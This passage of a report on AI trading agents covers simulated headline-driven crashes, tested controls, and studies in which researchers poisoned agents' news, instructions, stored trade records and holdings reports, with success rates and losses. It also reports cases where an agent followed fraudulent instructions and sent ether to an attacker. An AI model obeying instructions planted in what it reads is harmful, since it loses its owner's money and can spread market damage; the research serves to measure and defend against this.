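Wang and Saxena tried several controls. One requires a second source before an agent may act on a headline. Another freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. A third caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They also simulated the exchanges' Limit Up-Limit Down pause, with a price band of 5%. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

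| Agents and controls | False headline | Small sale | Large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The simulated band moves with the price, as real ones do. Because the agents' sales are spread over four minutes, the band falls along with the price, and the price never stays at the band's edge long enough to start a pause. The simulated share is also as thinly traded as a small company's, and the wider band used for most such shares would make a pause even less likely.

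The order freeze works because it is far more sensitive. It starts when the price falls within a minute by more than three standard deviations of its normal one-minute change. That threshold is only about 16 cents, or 0.16%, according to a rough calculation from the simulation's settings. In a calm market, one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents, so two or three such sales are enough to trigger the freeze and stop the rest.

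Because the freeze is that sensitive, it sometimes starts by mistake. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. False stops would probably be more frequent on a real share, because real prices make extreme moves more often than the simulation's normally distributed noise does. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut the false stops to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. With that threshold, the freeze and the hard limits together still prevented nearly all of the extra fall.

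Requiring a second source prevents the crash caused by the headline but doesn't stop agents from selling in response to prices. The check also has to work for almost all agents. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80% of runs. Checking only the source's name would be even weaker, because the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

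### A fixed rule that made the crash worse

The hard limits in the table stop an agent from trading but leave it with its shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which sells the shares once the agent has lost the same 3%. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

None of the language models did nearly as much damage as the stop-losses. Stop-loss sales involve no four-minute wait for a decision, so each round quickly triggers the next. Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares, and selling them all at once would lower the price by $48 even at the starting λ, which rises as the fall continues. The order freeze did not help because it held back the models' orders but let stop-loss sales through. All 150 runs with the freeze and the large sale still ended in collapse.

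Fixed rules are therefore not automatically safer than language models, because their effect depends on what they do when the price falls. The stop-loss, the trading limit and the order freeze are all fixed rules, but a stop-loss adds selling, which raises β, while a limit that stops trading reduces the agent's β to zero. The collapse would probably be smaller in a real market, because investors choose different stop-loss levels, exchange price bands would slow the fall, and bargain hunters might buy more aggressively than the simulated value traders.

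Stopping an agent from selling could hurt its owner if the bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than investors who kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This test favours the controls, because the value falls only once and the value traders know immediately where the price should end up. An investor in a real company may face more bad news while the agent cannot sell.

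The study does not include a hand-written program that reads headlines, which would be the most direct comparison. A keyword program like those that brokers described after the 2013 hoax would presumably have sold within milliseconds of the AP tweet. Luna held, while DeepSeek and Gemini sold four minutes later, by which time somebody might have denied the story.

### How much depends on the settings

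Wang and Saxena changed one part of the simulation at a time, using DeepSeek's responses unless otherwise stated.

| Change | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | Large sale without agents | Large sale with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
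| λ does not rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Headline reaches half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents have different clocks | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |

Faster agents made the large fall much deeper because they could react to it more than once before it ended. A firm that speeds up its language model to make it safer in a crash could therefore make it less safe, unless it also adds a freeze or a limit.

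Giving each agent its own interval of between 60 and 600 seconds made the biggest difference to the headline crash. The sales spread out, and only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed. Varied intervals are probably more realistic than a single one, since people run different designs on different computers. But they only raised the number of agents needed for a crash, and 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders similarly prevented the crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

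The researchers also tested whether fixed probabilities could fairly replace the model. In 15 runs, they asked Luna for a new decision for every agent during the ten minutes after the headline, using the prices that the agents' sales had produced. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, exactly as often as with the fixed probabilities.

The number of agents needed for a crash should not be applied to a real stock, because it follows directly from the assumption that value traders buy 80 shares per second for each dollar the price falls. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also hold $12 million of one thinly traded company, or $30,000 per investor. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to produce a crash in every run.

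The simulated market is also more stable than the real one in some ways. Its value traders always know what the share is worth and never leave, whereas many buyers left the real market in May 2010. The agents see prices and news but no order book, so a false order cannot mislead them directly. The experiment therefore does not show whether language-model agents are easier to spoof than the traders in earlier sections.

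It is uncertain how alike real agents would be. Of the 15 published designs Wang and Saxena examined, 14 read news and 12 had used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The code for some now supports newer models from several companies. Agents that use different models may still trade alike, since all three models in the experiment sold in response to the SEC report. Wang and Saxena also cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced a share together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

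### Altered news, records and posts

Other researchers asked how much money an agent's owner could lose if someone tampers with what the agent reads. They replayed recorded prices, so the agents' trades could not move the market.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared two trading agents that use a language model to make decisions. One agent chooses its own next step, and the other follows a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. Each started with $5,000 and traded shares from the Nasdaq-100 index for a month. The table shows their returns before and after the researchers altered one input.

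| What the researchers altered | Agent that chooses its own steps | Agent with a fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| News and social-media posts | 11.6% → 5.3% | No matching baseline → 5.8% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Stored record of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Report of current holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The 61% loss occurred because the altered report always showed that the agent owned a certain stock, so it kept selling shares it did not have. Its short position grew while the stock's price was rising. A position limit based on the broker's own records would have stopped the selling early. The other agent received a report that it owned none of the stock, so it kept buying and happened to profit from the rising price.

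Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence protects an agent against false news. The agent's 5.8% return is weak evidence for that, because they do not report its return with genuine news, and it earned only about 1% in the other unaltered tests. Luck could also easily explain the result, since the test covered a single month of trading without fees.

Changing an agent's decisions does not always cost its owner money. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, studied a team of agents that made daily decisions on bitcoin and four large US technology-related shares for the first three months of 2026. They counted how often tampering changed a decision to the one the attacker wanted, excluding days when the team would have made that decision anyway. False stories in a tenth of the news articles succeeded on 19% to 22% of the remaining days, and hidden instructions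 in a tenth of the social-media posts succeeded on 24% to 30%. Tampering with the input to the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision, succeeded on more than 95%.

Yet changing a single day's decision in that last way reduced the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by only $43 on average, and a typical successful attempt didn't change it at all. A changed decision loses no money if the agent has no shares to sell, and it can make money if the price then moves in the agent's favor. Attacks that continued for the whole period did more harm. One team, which decided by a majority vote of three analysts, beat a buy-and-hold investor by 12 percentage points without tampering, but lost almost all of that advantage when given false news or posts.

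Voting protected the team only in some cases. When one analyst read false news, the attacker could almost never force a decision to sell, but could force a decision to buy on 44% of eligible days. Often one of the other two analysts already wanted to buy, so the misled analyst supplied the second vote. These results are for GPT-4.1, and the pattern was less regular for the other model in the study.

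In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* by Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), a team of agents also did better than a single one. The researchers added persistently negative posts about Apple to the social-media posts that the agents read in November 2021. When these made up 30% of the posts, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a team with separate analysts for news, company accounts and social media, and 1.4 for a team with two coordinators. Posts that were randomly positive or negative slightly raised the return. The test covered only one share in one month, and if Apple's price had fallen sharply that month, the same negative posts might have saved the agents money.

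### Agents with real money

Most of the published designs are still research prototypes. Wang and Saxena checked the code of seven and found that none could send an order to a broker or enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. One paper described a risk-management agent and a stop-loss that were missing from its code. People who connect such a program to a brokerage account therefore have to add these controls themselves.

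Small investors have nevertheless started to use trading agents. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026, and had announced in July that all its US customers could let an agent trade options. The 1,500 simulated agents that crashed the deeper market would be about 1% of those accounts. But the number of accounts does not show how many hold the same share, use the same model or trade without asking their owner first. Options could add to the selling, because dealers may hedge them by selling the underlying share, as they sold the pound to hedge options in 2016.

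The losses reported so far involve individual accounts, not market crashes. Na and colleagues cite a case from March 2025 in which fraudulent instructions reportedly led a trading agent to send 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether to an attacker. In another case, an agent reportedly gave away about $442,000 by accident.

Central bankers are more concerned about many agents acting together. In April 2026 the Bank of England told a committee of Parliament that it was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI, with a focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach, which it denied. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was more critical of the Treasury, complaining that the government had yet to use its powers over critical outside suppliers to the financial system (The Star, *Bank of England says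 it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Those powers could matter if many firms' agents came to depend on the same few language models.

Two months later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown". The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports her concern that they might all respond to the same signal in the same way at the same moment. This is close to what happens in Wang and Saxena's headline runs. Economists at the International Monetary Fund had linked AI to more volatile markets in October 2024.

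Breeden also suggested that agents might require new rules. Existing order checks would do little against a crash like the simulated one, because an order to sell 300 shares would pass them, even if 400 customers each placed one. A broker could instead freeze agents' orders when the price falls sharply, since it can see both the price and its customers' positions, but it could not stop other brokers' customers from selling.
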